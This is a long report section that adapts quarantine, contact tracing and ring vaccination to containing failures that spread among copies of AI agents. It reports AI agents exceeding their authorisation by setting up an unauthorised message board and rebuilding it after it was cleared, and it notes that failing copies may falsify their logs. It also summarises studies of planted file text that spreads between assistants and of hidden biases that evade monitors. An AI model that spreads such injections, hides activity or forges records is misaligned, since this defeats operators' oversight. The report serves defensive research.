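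For Covid-19, the choice between quarantining contacts and actively monitoring them depended on the average time between one patient's first symptoms and those of the person they infected. Nobody knew this interval well in early 2020, and Peak, Kahn and colleagues (2020) ran simulations with two published estimates of it in *Comparative Impact of Individual Quarantine vs. Active Monitoring of Contacts*.

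| Assumed interval between cases | Transmission before symptoms | Median R with monitoring | Median R with quarantine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.8 days | 20.5% | 1.55 | 0.57 |
| 7.5 days | 0.065% | 0.54 | 0.49 |

With the shorter interval, quarantining an infected contact instead of monitoring them prevented almost one new infection on average. But most people in quarantine are not infected. During the SARS epidemic, Taiwan quarantined 55,632 contacts, and only 24 turned out to have the disease. If Covid-19 contacts were infected as rarely, health workers would have to quarantine nearly 2,500 of them to prevent one infection with the shorter interval, and almost 54,000 with the longer one.

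Unlike a health service, an operator can let an exposed copy keep working but hold each message until a program has checked it, which removes the gap between visits. Such monitoring would be nearly as safe as quarantine for failures that the program can recognise, but the operator would still have to cut the copy off to contain any others.

### How fast a worm or a failure has to be stopped

Computer worms show how little time there may be to isolate infected copies. In January 2003, the Slammer worm exploited a flaw in Microsoft's database software. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that the number of infected machines at first doubled every 8.5 seconds. At that rate, one infected machine would become 75,000 in less than two and a half minutes. The worm slowed as it clogged the networks it was using, but it still reached more than 90%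 of vulnerable machines within ten minutes.

*Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) traces this speed to the worm's size. It fitted into a single 404-byte packet, which an infected machine could send to random addresses without waiting for a reply. Early in the outbreak, the average infected machine sent about 4,000 packets a second. The worm contained no code to cause damage, but its traffic disrupted cash machines and led to cancelled flights.

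Network administrators at many sites were blocking the worm's packets within an hour, but by then it had infected almost every machine it could. Moore and colleagues add that a worm that stopped sending packets after ten minutes might have gone unidentified for hours or days, leaving tens of thousands of compromised machines for its author to use later.

In *Internet Quarantine* (2003), Moore, Shannon and colleagues used simulations to test how fast a defence would have to be to contain a worm like Code Red, which had infected almost 360,000 machines in 2001. They simulated two methods. Blacklisting blocks all traffic from each machine known to carry the worm, much like isolating a patient. Content filtering blocks any packet that contains the worm's code, whichever machine sends it. The aim was to keep the worm to 1% of vulnerable machines over 24 hours in at least 95 of 100 simulated outbreaks.

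Blacklisting succeeded only if it cut off each machine within 20 minutes of infection. With 360,000 vulnerable machines scattered over 4.3 billion addresses, an infected machine sending ten probes a second finds a new victim about every 20 minutes. Cutting it off sooner keeps R, the average number of other machines it infects, below one. Content filtering could take up to two hours, because defenders need to identify the worm only once and can then block it everywhere.

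Faster worms leave less time to respond. Against a worm that sent 1,000 probes a second, even content filtering had to begin within about two minutes. All these figures are for a defence in which every machine on the internet takes part.

More realistic defences left some routes open. Filters at the 100 best-connected internet providers covered 98.9% of the routes between vulnerable machines, but a worm sending 100 probes a second still infected 18% of those machines within a day, however fast the filters came on. At that speed, an infected machine would reach roughly 700 vulnerable ones a day without filters, so with 1.1% of the routes open it can still infect seven or eight. The placement of filters mattered more than their number. Filters at half of all customer networks, more than 5,000 of them, worked much less well than filters at the 100 providers.

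The same reasoning gives deadlines for a population of copies. Suppose a failing copy passes the failure on at a steady rate from the moment it acquires it. The operator has to isolate each case within about 1.44 doubling times (1/0.693) of that moment. To keep the failure to 1% of a million copies by blocking it everywhere at once, the operator has about 13.3 doubling times from the first case, because 2^13.3 is roughly 10,000.

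| Doubling time | Deadline for isolating each case | Deadline for blocking the failure everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 35 hours | 13 days |
| 1 hour | 87 minutes | 13 hours |
| 1 minute | 87 seconds | 13 minutes |
| 8.5 seconds, as with Slammer | 12 seconds | Under 2 minutes |

Detection uses up much of this time. With hourly doubling and 100 random tests an hour, the operator would discover the failure, on average, when about 7,000 copies had it, leaving half an hour before it reached 10,000. Some outbreaks also spread much faster than average by chance, so an operator who plans for the average outbreak will often be too late. In the simulations of Code Red, the worm infected an average of 55% of vulnerable machines within four hours, but at least 80% in the fastest 5% of outbreaks.

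People can make these decisions if the number of affected copies doubles once a day, and perhaps if it doubles once an hour, but not if it doubles every minute. How fast a failure spreads depends largely on how often copies read each other's work, which the operator can control. If copies hand over work once a day, a failure that travels only with finished work can pass from one copy to the next at most once a day. *Internet Quarantine* describes a similar limit on how often each computer may contact new ones. If every computer had this limit, it could slow a worm by up to ten times without disturbing most ordinary traffic. The number of infected computers would still grow exponentially, so the limit would only delay the outbreak.

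### Pausing, restoring and replaying copies

An operator can isolate a copy more completely than a hospital can isolate a patient. The operator can pause the copy, which stops both the failure and its transmission, and save a snapshot of its exact state. The operator can also pause every copy at once. This resembles content filtering but doesn't require anyone to identify the failure first. The operator can then work out which copies to restart while nothing is spreading.

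The operator has to keep a quarantined copy running and hold back everything it writes. A person in quarantine either falls ill or stays well as the days pass, but a paused copy doesn't change, so pausing it can't show whether it has acquired a failure. The quarantine should last as long as the longest incubation period, measured in the copy's own experience, which could mean counting tasks instead of days. The operator could shorten it by running the copy faster. But if the failure shows only on a certain kind of task, the quarantine has to include that kind, or an infected copy will pass.

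Snapshots also let the operator return a copy to an earlier, healthy state. Suppose the operator saves a snapshot every hour and a copy picks up a failure at 10:20 that nobody notices until the following afternoon. The snapshot from 10:00 is clean, but all the later ones contain the failure. An operator who keeps snapshots for only 24 hours would have deleted the clean one. The operator therefore has to keep snapshots for at least as long as the longest incubation period, for the same reason that a quarantine has to last that long. Restoring the 10:00 snapshot also erases everything the copy has learned since then. If copies are minds with experiences of their own, that loss matters morally as well as practically.

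If the operator has recorded everything that reached the copy, including any random numbers it used, it can replay the hours after 10:00 exactly. It can then leave out one message at a time until the failure no longer appears. The operator can also use replays to measure q. It could restore a failed copy to several points in its past, let it exchange messages with fresh copies in a closed environment, and see when it begins to pass the failure on. If the copy begins to do this well before any test detects the failure, isolation will probably not be enough. Epidemiologists must piece this information together from patients' memories of whom they met and when they first felt ill.

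Separating copies also interrupts the useful work they do. Administrators could block the Slammer worm's packets without much harm because few important services used the same channel. If the worm had used the channel that carries ordinary web pages, blocking it might have done more damage than the worm. Likewise, if copies run a power grid or answer emergency calls, pausing them all could do more damage than the failure itself.

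Copies may also depend on one another. Suppose an operator's copies work in teams of ten, and a team can't continue without all its members. If the operator quarantines 5% of copies at random, about 40% of teams will lose at least one member and have to stop (1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 0.40). Quarantining the same number of copies as whole teams would stop only 5% of teams. It would also match how a failure is likely to spread, since teammates exchange the most messages.

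A restored copy is also just as susceptible as it was before. People who recover from an infection often have some immunity, which slows an outbreak. If R is 2 and half the population has become immune, each case causes only about one new case. But if an operator restores half of its copies after they fail, the restored copies can all fail again, so R is still 2.

An outbreak can return even after the operator has removed every trace of it. Anderson describes OpenAI agents that set up an unauthorised message board while attacking another company. OpenAI unknowingly cleared the board, and the agents eventually set it up again. A restored copy may also be reinfected by reading the same harmful file again. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) spread ideas among AI agents, and the ideas survived the erasure of the agents' working memory because the agents had written them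 into files.

An operator that restores copies therefore also has to remove the source of the failure or make the copies resistant to it, and this repair can take much longer than the outbreak. The Code Red worm spread widely within a day, but fixing the flaw on most of the affected machines took 16 days. An operator that controls all its copies could install a known fix faster. Until it has one, it might keep the restored copies apart or give them only work that doesn't expose them.

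### Influence that neither side notices

Isolation depends on somebody recognising a case. In *Thought Virus*, Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026) studied a kind of influence that might go unnoticed because the messages carrying it never mention what it changes.

The experiment relied on strange associations between numbers and animals. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small language model, is more likely to name the lion as its favourite animal when told in its instructions that it loves the number 613. Weckbecker and colleagues tried all 1,000 three-digit numbers to find the ten with the strongest effect for each of ten animals. They then arranged six agents in a chain, with each writing only to the next. They told the first to love one of those numbers and spread its enthusiasm, and gave the other five ordinary instructions. Afterwards, they asked each agent 200 times for its favourite animal.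 They discarded conversations in which an agent had named the target animal, which made up less than 1% of the total.

Talking about any number changed the answers somewhat, so the fairest comparison is with conversations about random numbers. The first agent named the lion about 20 times as often, on average, with the ten numbers linked to lions as with random numbers. The second agent named it six times as often, and the sixth about twice as often. The effect reached the third agent for nearly all ten animals, but in the sixth it was statistically clear for only three.

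A second test used a chain of three agents and multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions. Weckbecker and colleagues compared numbers that made the model more accurate with numbers that made it less accurate. The third agent averaged 74.2% correct with the first kind and 73.8% with the second. The model scored 78.7% when it had not talked about numbers, so the conversation lowered accuracy more than ten times as much as the hidden influence did.

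The hidden effect on truthfulness was therefore real but tiny, and the animal preferences were harmless. The messages never mentioned lions, but they did mention the number 613, so a monitor looking for sudden enthusiasm for that number could have detected it. The monitor could not have learned from the messages that the number affected how the agents felt about lions. Anderson considers this kind of spread much harder to filter or monitor than the spread of openly stated ideas.

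In Fraser and colleagues' formula, q is close to 1 for a failure that nobody can recognise, so isolating recognised cases barely changes R. But the bias weakened as it passed along the chain, and the sixth agent was much less biased than the first. Measles does not weaken in this way, since someone who catches it from a mild case can become as ill as anyone else. In a long chain, an influence like this bias may fade out without intervention. When thousands of copies read the work of one central copy, this protection is weaker, because they are all only one step from the source. Weckbecker and colleagues expect networks of that shape to be especially vulnerable, though they tested only chains.

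Identical copies are also more vulnerable than a mixed group. The link between a number and an animal is specific to the model, so an agent built on a different model might pick up the preference for 613 without preferring lions. It could still pass the number on, like a healthy carrier of a disease. Putting a different model between two groups of copies would therefore help only if it removed irrelevant details from their messages.

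Hidden influence can also pass through training. *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (2026) relates Weckbecker and colleagues' result to subliminal learning, in which one model picks up another's traits by training on text that never mentions them. If an operator trained the next version of a model on text the current copies wrote, a hidden bias could reach every new copy at once, even if the operator had kept the old copies from exchanging any messages.

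During the Covid-19 pandemic, health services found infections without symptoms by testing large numbers of people who felt well. An operator can do the same by regularly comparing each copy's answers with those of the archived original. This would lower q, because the operator could isolate a biased copy before the bias affected its work. The questions would have to cover the right subject, since a test of arithmetic and honesty would not have revealed a new fondness for lions.

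## Contact tracing: following a failure forward and back to its source

Isolation works only on recognised cases. To find the rest, health workers ask each patient whom they have met, and an operator could similarly look up which other copies a failing copy has interacted with. Forward tracing looks for anyone a case may have infected, while backward tracing looks for the source of the case's own infection.

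### Why the source is worth finding

Health workers tracing forward from a Covid-19 patient usually ask about contacts starting two days before symptoms began, when the patient probably became infectious. To find who infected the patient, they have to ask about the whole incubation period, and Japanese tracers asked about 14 days. Once they know the source, they can trace forward again to everyone else that person infected.

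This extra work is worthwhile when a few cases cause most of the infections. Suppose ten people infect 20 others between them, but one of the ten infects 11 and the other nine infect one each. Tracing forward from one of the ten finds two people on average. Tracing back from one of the 20 has an 11 in 20 chance of reaching the person who infected 11, which leads to ten further cases, so the average is 5.5. A person who infects many others is easier to find by tracing back because more cases lead to them.

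Epidemiologists measure this unevenness with the dispersion parameter, k. When k is small, most cases infect nobody and a few infect many people, which is known as superspreading. The number of people each case infects is usually modelled as a negative binomial distribution, which has mean R and variance R + R²/k. Tracing back from a random case is x times as likely to reach a source that infected x people as one that infected a single person. Endo, Leclerc and colleagues (2021), in *Implication of backward contact tracing in the presence of overdispersed transmission*, show that such a source has therefore infected, on average,

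E(x²)/E(x) = 1 + R(1 + 1/k) people.

Backward tracing can find R(1 + 1/k) cases in addition to the one that led to the source. With an R of 2 and a k of 0.5, that is six cases, compared with two for forward tracing.

Estimates of k for Covid-19 mostly lie between 0.1 and 0.5. If R is 1.2 and k is 0.2, only about 8% of all cases infect at least five people, but 62% of the sources that tracers reach by working backwards have infected that many.

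The six other cases have probably infected people by the time tracers find them, so the main benefit comes from tracing their contacts. With an R of 2, those six and the original case infect an average of 14 people, whereas forward tracing alone would reach only the two infected by the original case. In practice the gain is smaller. Suppose tracers identify the source 80% of the time and find 80% of the people each known case infected, while 20% of the other cases would be found anyway. Forward tracing then starts from 2.2 cases on average, and tracing in both directions starts from 5.3, or 2.4 times as many. Endo and colleagues found that adding backward tracing typically doubled or tripled the share of later cases that tracing prevented.

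Kojaku, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues found a similar bias in contact networks in *The effectiveness of backward contact tracing in networks* (2020). Someone with 20 contacts is about twice as likely to catch a disease as someone with ten, and then has about twice as many people to pass it to. Backward tracing is therefore about four times as likely to reach the person with 20. Tracers don't need to know who infected whom, because they can look for the people or gatherings that appear most often across patients' histories.

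Kojaku and colleagues also overstated their case when they called backward tracing "profoundly more effective" than forward tracing. They simulated each epidemic to its end and then removed everyone downstream of each isolated person, although many of those people would have caught the disease from someone else. In *Comparing the efficiency of forward and backward contact tracing* (2022), Juul and Strogatz simulated tracing while the epidemic was still spreading, and each isolation prevented one or two infections instead of about 20. Backward tracing did slightly better when infectiousness was constant, and forward tracing did slightly better when it peaked around the start of symptoms, as with Covid-19.

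However, Juul and Strogatz's version of backward tracing isolated only the source. Most of Endo and colleagues' gain comes from tracing the source's other contacts, which Juul and Strogatz left out. Their result shows that isolating a source may come too late to prevent much transmission, because the source has been infected for longer than the people it infected.

In the Belgian study *Empirical evidence on the efficiency of backward contact tracing in COVID-19*, Raymenants, Geenen and colleagues (2022) asked 659 infected students about their contacts over the seven days before symptoms or diagnosis, instead of the usual two. Asking about the longer period identified 42% more cases. Of the additional contacts, 14.6% were infected, close to the 17.2% among the usual contacts. But tracers caught the additional cases 1.8 days later in their infections, which left 28% less transmission to prevent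 per case. If quarantine worked equally well for both groups, the extra cases would have added about 30% to the transmission prevented (0.42 × 0.72).

A Dutch pilot, *The value of manual backward contact tracing to control COVID-19 in practice*, found that backward tracing added no value. Fraser, Hughes and colleagues (2024) point out in *Added value of backward contact tracing for COVID-19*, a letter from the UK Health Security Agency, that the Netherlands was almost completely locked down at the time. The health service already knew about more than half of the suspected sources, most of whom were household, school or work contacts. Backward tracing should help most where strangers mix, as in bars.

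### Speed and coverage

Tracing has to reach contacts before they infect others. In *Quantifying SARS-CoV-2 transmission suggests epidemic control with digital contact tracing*, Ferretti, Wymant and colleagues (2020) estimated that early in the epidemic a Covid-19 patient infected two people on average, 0.9 of them before having any symptoms. About 62% of transmission did not come from direct contact with a symptomatic person, which exceeds the 50% limit that Fraser and colleagues' condition sets when R is 2. Isolating patients therefore could not stop the epidemic, and tracing contacts by telephone was too slow to prevent enough of the remaining transmission. Ferretti and colleagues proposed a phone app that would record nearby phones and alert their owners as soon as the user tested positive.

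Other models also found that delay can cancel out the benefit of high coverage. The review *The role of digital tools and emerging devices in COVID-19 contact tracing* describes one in which physical distancing had already cut R to 1.2. Perfect tracing without delay lowered it to 0.8, but if test results took three days or more, even tracing every contact could not bring R below 1. *Successful contact tracing systems for COVID-19 rely on effective quarantine and isolation* found that when tracing took more than five days on average, the share of contacts traced hardly mattered.

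In September and October 2020, 15,861 positive results in England accidentally failed to load into the national tracing system, which made it possible to measure the effects of delay. *Evaluating the impact on health outcomes of an event* (Findlater, Pierotti and colleagues, 2023) compared these cases with others from the same days. Tracing took about six days for the delayed cases instead of three. Two steps down the chain, 7.9% of contacts outside the household became infected, compared with 5.9% where tracing had been on time. Hospital admissions and deaths did not clearly differ, although an earlier model had suggested 30% to 40% more deaths. The ordinary service was also slow and reached only 58% of the first group of contacts, so the comparison provides little evidence of what fast tracing could achieve.

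Coverage was the main weakness of the app that England and Wales launched that month. Both people in a contact need the app, so its effect depends on the square of the share who use it. At peak use, 29% of people over 16 had tracing switched on. If they had been spread evenly, the app would have covered about 8% of contacts (0.29²). Only around half of the users who tested positive agreed to let it alert others.

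Even so, Kendall, Tsallis and colleagues (2023), in *Epidemiological impacts of the NHS COVID-19 app in England and Wales*, estimated that the app prevented about a million cases in its first year, plausibly between 450,000 and 1.4 million. Its alerts usually arrived within four hours, and it could handle any number of cases, whereas human tracers reached fewer contacts per case when infections surged. Small effects also compound, so if an app prevents 2% of transmission in every generation, daily cases will be about 30% lower than without it after 18 generations, or three months with a five-day generation time.

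The estimated number of cases prevented by the app depends heavily on the method. For the app's first three months, *The epidemiological impact of the NHS COVID-19 App* (2021) estimated 284,000 by modelling the alerts and 594,000 by comparing similar neighbouring areas. The review *Effective contact tracing for COVID-19* rated the certainty of the observational evidence for contact tracing in general as very low, although all of it pointed towards a benefit.

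### Logs and family trees

An operator with full server records could trace copies faster and more completely than any health service has traced people. Three kinds of record would cover most routes.

| Record | Tracing forward from a case | Tracing back from a case |
|---|---|---|
| Message log, with sender, recipient and time | Copies it wrote to | Copies that wrote to it |
| File log, with who wrote and who read each version | Copies that read what it wrote | Files it read, and who wrote them |
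| Family tree, with the saved state each copy started from | Copies made from it | The state it started from, and other copies of that state |

The family tree shows connections that contact lists miss. In an earlier example, a copy learned something false on Monday and became the template for fifty more on Tuesday. Those fifty may never exchange a message. If one fails on Friday, its messages and files may look harmless, but investigators can use the family tree to trace it to the template and the other 49. In epidemiological terms, the template is an extreme superspreader, because one round of copying created fifty cases.

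The operator can also test the template's old snapshots to find out when it acquired the failure. With a year of hourly snapshots (8,760), the operator can test the middle one, then the middle of whichever half must contain the change, and so on, for at most 14 tests. This works only if the test is reliable and the failure persists once acquired. The operator then has to check every copy made from a snapshot taken after the change, including copies restored from backups.

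If nobody knows how a failure spreads, the operator can follow Kojaku and colleagues and look for files that appear in many cases' histories. A raw count would mislead, because a style guide that every copy reads would always rank near the top. The operator has to compare failed copies with healthy ones, as investigators did when they traced the Louisiana outbreak to a grocery store.

Searching these records might take seconds, so most of the remaining delay would come before anyone recognises the first case. Unlike people, copies would also have no choice about being traced or quarantined. People may not be able to afford to comply. Hits Radio's *UK Covid Inquiry*, a summary of the official inquiry's November 2026 report on testing and tracing, lists too little financial and practical support among the obstacles to self-isolation.

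### Files that keep infecting

*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) comes closest so far to measuring how a failure passes between copies through files. Its largest experiment ran 12 simulations, each with 30 AI assistants built on one model. The assistants were nearly copies in this report's sense, but began with different background memories. Each worked for its own user and could not message the others, but users shared files. The researchers planted text in three files designed to make an assistant remember a claim or instruction and include it in files it wrote later. An assistant counted as infected once it took up the claim or instruction.

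The researchers used logs to trace the infections. They linked two assistants whenever one read something the other had written, and assumed that each case came from the last file it had read from an infected assistant or from one of the planted files. The assumption seems sound because 90% of the infected assistants that had not started with a planted file had read only one file known to be infected by the time they were infected.

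The table gives R for assistants infected in the first 15 time steps, while most of the others were still healthy. The last column shows the results of Endo and colleagues' formula for these figures.

| Model | Assistants infected | R for early cases | k | Other cases from the same source, by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 60–80% | 1.3 | Over 1,000 | 1.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 90–100% | 1.6 | 1.18 | 2.9 |
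| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 90–100% | 1.6 | 0.62 | 4.2 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 77–97% | 2.1 | 0.37 | 7.8 |

Across all the simulations, 53% of infected assistants infected nobody, while the most prolific 20% caused 69% of transmissions. Assistants infected late had less time to infect others, but this only partly explains the pattern. Among those infected in the first half of the simulation, 43% still infected nobody, and the most prolific 20% caused 62% of transmissions.

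Backward tracing should therefore find much more than forward tracing with some models and no more with others. With GPT-5.6 Luna, no assistant infected more than three others. The figures are rough because each R is based on 19 to 30 early cases, and a single assistant that infected 19 others raised the result for Kimi-K2.6. They also describe text that people designed to spread, so an accidental failure would probably have a lower R.

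The assistants whose work was read by the most others spread the infection most. Being well connected did not make an assistant more susceptible. Among assistants active for at least five turns, 93% of the well-connected ones and 92% of the others became infected.

Much of the spread came from individual files. An assistant running on DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote one at step 5 that directly infected 14 others over the next 41 steps. The file accounted for 22 of the 30 infections in that simulation, including those the 14 passed on. In another simulation, the first assistant to read a planted file resisted it, but the file stayed in use and infected three later readers. Those three and the assistants infected downstream of them accounted for 25 of the 28 infections.

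These files are carrier artifacts, and they resemble contaminated objects or the well at the county fair. Ferretti and colleagues treat infection from contaminated surroundings as a separate route because a patient who caught the disease that way may never have met the person who left it there. A tracer who looked only for contact between assistants would likewise have found nothing, because there was none. Virus on a surface decays within days, but a file stays just as infectious for as long as it exists, and anyone can duplicate it or quote from it. Infections descending from one planted file stopped for 23 steps and then resumed, so an operator who had declared the outbreak over after 20 quiet steps would have been wrong.

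For the same reason, clearing an assistant's memory would not end such an outbreak. Suppose a fifth of the files the assistant reads afterwards are infected and it picks up the failure from 70% of those, which is close to the lowest rates in *Share-Borne AI Virus*. Each file then has a 14% chance of reinfecting it, and the chance of reinfection after ten files is 78%. The operator therefore has to trace the files as well as the copies, starting with everything each case wrote after it became infected. Those files have to be withdrawn or cleaned before any copy's memory is restored.

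### Where tracing breaks down

Missing records make long chains harder to trace. The longest chain in *Share-Borne AI Virus* had eight links. If a log captured a random 90% of reads, an investigator would have a 43% chance (0.9^8) of following all eight links back to the start. Gaps are also seldom random. Copies may use a channel that nobody thought to record, like the unauthorised message board in the OpenAI incident that the evaluator METR later reconstructed.

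Logs can also be false, because a failing copy that keeps its own records may omit or invent entries. Its account is no more trustworthy than a patient's memory. Automatic server records are safer, as long as copies can't edit them. Independent evidence helps too. By early March 2020, Singapore had traced 75 of its 92 locally infected Covid-19 patients to a known case or place, but it needed police investigators to do so.

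Complete logs would also expose everything a mind has read and written. If copies have interests of their own, that is far more intrusive than a list of phones that were near each other. Tracing requires only a record of who read what and when, so an operator could keep the contents sealed until a file or copy came under suspicion. Restricting data in this way can make tracing harder to evaluate. The British app's data were anonymous and aggregated, which limited what Kendall and colleagues could learn about how well it worked. As with genetic testing, finding a defect in one copy also reveals something about all its relatives, including those whose owners never agreed to an investigation.

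The last difficulty is that every copy may count as a contact. If each copy reads the work of 50 others a day, going back two steps reaches up to 2,500 copies and three steps up to 125,000. *Digital proximity tracing on empirical contact networks for pandemic control* found that stricter policies contained Covid-19 better but sent many people into quarantine needlessly. The best compromise counted only contacts longer than 15 to 20 minutes and closer than two to three metres. Tracing the contacts of contacts did not help. Alerts are also less informative when infection is common. In May 2021, people the British app had alerted were 26 times as likely to test positive as the general population, but at other times only about twice as likely.

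An operator could prioritize copies that saved something from a suspect file to memory over those that only opened it. If every copy has read the file, tracing can't narrow the search, but the operator can still test the file on fresh copies. The test might miss some danger, because copies with different memories can react differently to the same text. One GPT-5.6 Luna assistant read six infected versions of files and never picked up the failure, though most of the others in its simulations did.

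## Ring vaccination: protecting the contacts of each case

Once tracers know whom a case may have infected, health workers can vaccinate those contacts as well as quarantine them. This method, ring vaccination, helped eradicate smallpox, and researchers have since tested it against Ebola. An operator could similarly repair only the copies around each failure. But it may not need rings, because it could also repair every copy at once, an option no health service has ever had.

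### From mass vaccination to rings

When WHO began its campaign to eradicate smallpox in 1966, it planned to vaccinate almost everybody. On 4 December that year, a missionary asked William Foege, an American doctor working for CDC in eastern Nigeria, to look at a possible case in a remote area. Foege confirmed smallpox, but had little vaccine and learned that no more was coming. According to Emory University's *The smallpox chronicles*, the local missionaries spoke to one another by radio at seven every evening. Foege gave each of them an area of the map, and they sent runners to every village. A day later, the team knew where the smallpox was. It used most of its vaccine in those villages and the rest in three places where the disease seemed likely to spread next through market and family ties. The outbreak stopped within four weeks.

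Others had tried similar methods. Sharma, Sharma and Singh (2024), in *Etymologia*, trace the idea back to the 18th century and mention that the English town of Leicester introduced prompt reporting, isolation and quarantine for smallpox in 1877. The name came from C. W. Dixon, who fought an outbreak in Tripolitania, now part of Libya, shortly after the Second World War. Lane (2006), in *Mass Vaccination and Surveillance/Containment in the Eradication of Smallpox*, recounts that Dixon's workers vaccinated everyone in a tent where they found a case, and people in the surrounding tents only if any vaccine was left.

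Eastern Nigeria adopted Foege's approach and eliminated smallpox in about five months after vaccinating 750,000 of its 12 million people. In 1968 CDC extended it to the rest of its programme in West and Central Africa. Finding cases was difficult because official reports in Nigeria covered only about 5% of them. Teams took pictures of the disease to markets and schools and asked whether anyone had seen a person with it. They isolated patients at home, since families hid sick relatives from the smallpox hospitals, where care was poor. Then they listed each patient's contacts and vaccinated all of them, sometimes staying overnight to catch villagers who had been away at work. Someone watched the contacts for fever so that the team could isolate any who developed one before they became infectious. Finally, the team vaccinated the contacts' own contacts, often a whole village, in case the vaccine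 had failed in someone or the team had missed a person who was already infected.

Eradication followed quickly, but ring vaccination was not the only cause. About 40 million people in the region, roughly 35% of the population, had been vaccinated by June 1968, and mass vaccination continued alongside the rings. Eastern Nigeria was also an easy place to start, because outbreaks there tended to arrive from the north and didn't persist. Sierra Leone provides better evidence that rings work. It had the highest reported rate of smallpox in Africa in 1967, yet seven of its 13 districts were free of the disease before mass vaccination was due to begin there.

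### Why smallpox suited the method

Smallpox patients developed a distinctive rash that people without medical training could recognise. They weren't infectious during the first three days or so of fever, and afterwards most were too ill to move around. Lane reports that a patient rarely infected more than three others, usually people who had spent a long time face to face with them. A measles patient in the same region often infected six or more, and those chains of infection were hard to trace.

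The smallpox vaccine also worked after exposure, so tracers could help people who had already caught the virus. An infected person took 12 to 15 days to become infectious, and vaccination within about three days of contact could still prevent the illness. For a copy, the equivalent of those 12 to 15 days is the time between reading a harmful file and either failing or writing something that spreads the failure. That may be only seconds, unless the operator delays outgoing messages.

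### Ring vaccination and the herd immunity threshold

Mass vaccination can stop an outbreak without reaching everybody. If a share p of the population is immune and people mix at random, each case infects R × (1 − p) others. The outbreak shrinks when that number is below 1, which requires

p > 1 − 1/R.

This minimum, called the herd immunity threshold, is 50% for an R of 2, 80% for an R of 5 and 90% for an R of 10. An imperfect vaccine raises it. If R is 5 and a vaccine prevents only 70% of infections, R falls only to 1.5 even if everyone is vaccinated.

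But people don't mix at random, and those who miss vaccination often live together. Foege's team ran a textbook mass vaccination in the Nigerian city of Abakaliki, and a survey found that 88% of the population had been effectively vaccinated. Shortly afterwards the city had an outbreak of 33 cases, mostly in a church whose members refused the vaccine. *Remarkable solutions to impossible problems* reports that more than 95% of Central Java's 23 million people had received the vaccine by 1969, but there were over 1,700 cases that year, nearly all among people the vaccinators had missed. An operator that had updated 90% of its copies might have the same problem. If R is 5, each case will cause 0.5 new ones on average when the old copies are evenly scattered, but can still cause five when the old copies all work with one another.

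Ring vaccination has to meet the same threshold, but only among the people each case would otherwise infect. With an R of 5, health workers must prevent more than four of every five infections around each case, by any combination of isolation and vaccination. They need far less vaccine than a mass campaign, but they have to find each case's contacts in time.

### When rings fail

Kretzschmar, van den Hof and colleagues (2004), in *Ring Vaccination and Smallpox Control*, calculated how fast and thorough ring vaccination has to be. They simulated a smallpox outbreak that began with one case in a population without immunity. R, the average number of people each case infects, was 5.23, and isolating diagnosed patients lowered it to 1.65. Also vaccinating 95% of household and other close contacts within a day, and half of casual contacts within three days, lowered it to 0.67.

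In the average outbreak, 209 people received the vaccine and 15 fell ill, five of whom died. Mass vaccination in a city of a million would have had to protect about 810,000 people to reach the threshold. The average outbreak lasted 82 days, but the longest lasted 334, and the largest had 123 cases.

Rings with this coverage failed if the original R was above about 7, or above 10 if health workers also monitored the contacts they found and prevented them from infecting others. Without this monitoring, a delay of more than one day in recognising cases greatly reduced the chance of control. Casual contacts, who are the hardest to find, accounted for 94% of the remaining transmission.

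An outbreak can still be large and slow to end when R is just below 1. When Kretzschmar and colleagues doubled the original R to 10.46, health workers had to vaccinate 80% of casual contacts to bring it to 0.91. The average outbreak then infected 101 people, not counting those whom the vaccine saved from illness, and lasted 229 days. Each case that exists when control begins leads to an average of 1/(1 − R) cases in total, including itself. That is about three cases when R is 0.67, 11 when it is 0.91 and 25 when it is 0.96.

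Ring vaccination also requires enough staff and access to contacts. *Logistics of community smallpox control through contact tracing and ring vaccination* concludes that vaccinating contacts of contacts helps health workers get ahead of the chain of infection, provided they have the capacity. In the Ebola simulations of *Vaccination strategies to control Ebola epidemics*, rings steadily improved the chance of ending an epidemic if vaccinators could reach every household, but not if more than 10% of households were inaccessible. An operator could have similar difficulty reaching copies that customers run on their own computers.

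Smallpox experts disagreed about how much these weaknesses matter. Lane objects to a 2002 model by Kaplan and colleagues, which favoured mass vaccination, because it assumed that tracers would find only half of all contacts and that patients would infect others before showing symptoms. Neither assumption fits the history of smallpox, and Lane cites eight other modelling studies in favour of containment. Kaplan's assumptions may be realistic for copied minds, though. Kretzschmar and colleagues recommend that any ring vaccination plan state in advance when to switch to mass vaccination.

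### The Ebola trial in Guinea

The Ebola ça Suffit! ("Ebola, that's enough!") trial used rings to test an unproven vaccine during the West African epidemic. Its results are in Henao-Restrepo, Camacho and colleagues (2017), *Efficacy and effectiveness of an rVSV-vectored vaccine in preventing Ebola virus disease*. After each new case, a team listed the patient's contacts, including anyone who had visited the patient or prepared the body for burial. The team then listed the contacts of those contacts, who were mainly neighbours. A typical ring had about 80 people. The researchers randomly assigned 51 rings to immediate vaccination and 47 to vaccination 21 days later. Children, pregnant or breastfeeding women and seriously ill people could not take part.

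The trial used delayed rings instead of a placebo group. *The ring vaccination trial*, the paper that sets out the design, explains that a placebo was unacceptable in Guinea because it would have left high-risk people without a vaccine that might work.

The researchers counted only cases that began at least ten days after random assignment, because anyone who fell ill sooner had probably caught Ebola before the vaccine could take effect. The result also depends on which groups of people they compared.

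| People compared | Cases in immediate rings | Cases in delayed rings | Estimated protection (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those vaccinated at once, against everyone eligible | 0 of 2,108 | 16 of 3,075 | 100% (68.9 to 100) |
| Those vaccinated at once, against those who agreed at the first visit | 0 of 2,108 | 10 of 1,429 | 100% (63.5 to 100) |
| Everyone eligible, vaccinated or not | 7 of 3,212 | 16 of 3,075 | 64.6% (−46.5 to 91.4) |
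| Everyone in the ring | 10 of 4,513 | 22 of 4,529 | 64.6% (−44.2 to 91.3) |

The headline figure of 100% comes from the first row, which compares people who accepted the vaccine with a group that included people who refused it. The two groups may have differed in other ways. Henao-Restrepo and colleagues added analyses that others had suggested, including the one in the second row, where both groups had agreed to take part. The estimate was still 100%, but the evidence was weaker because all ten cases were in four rings.

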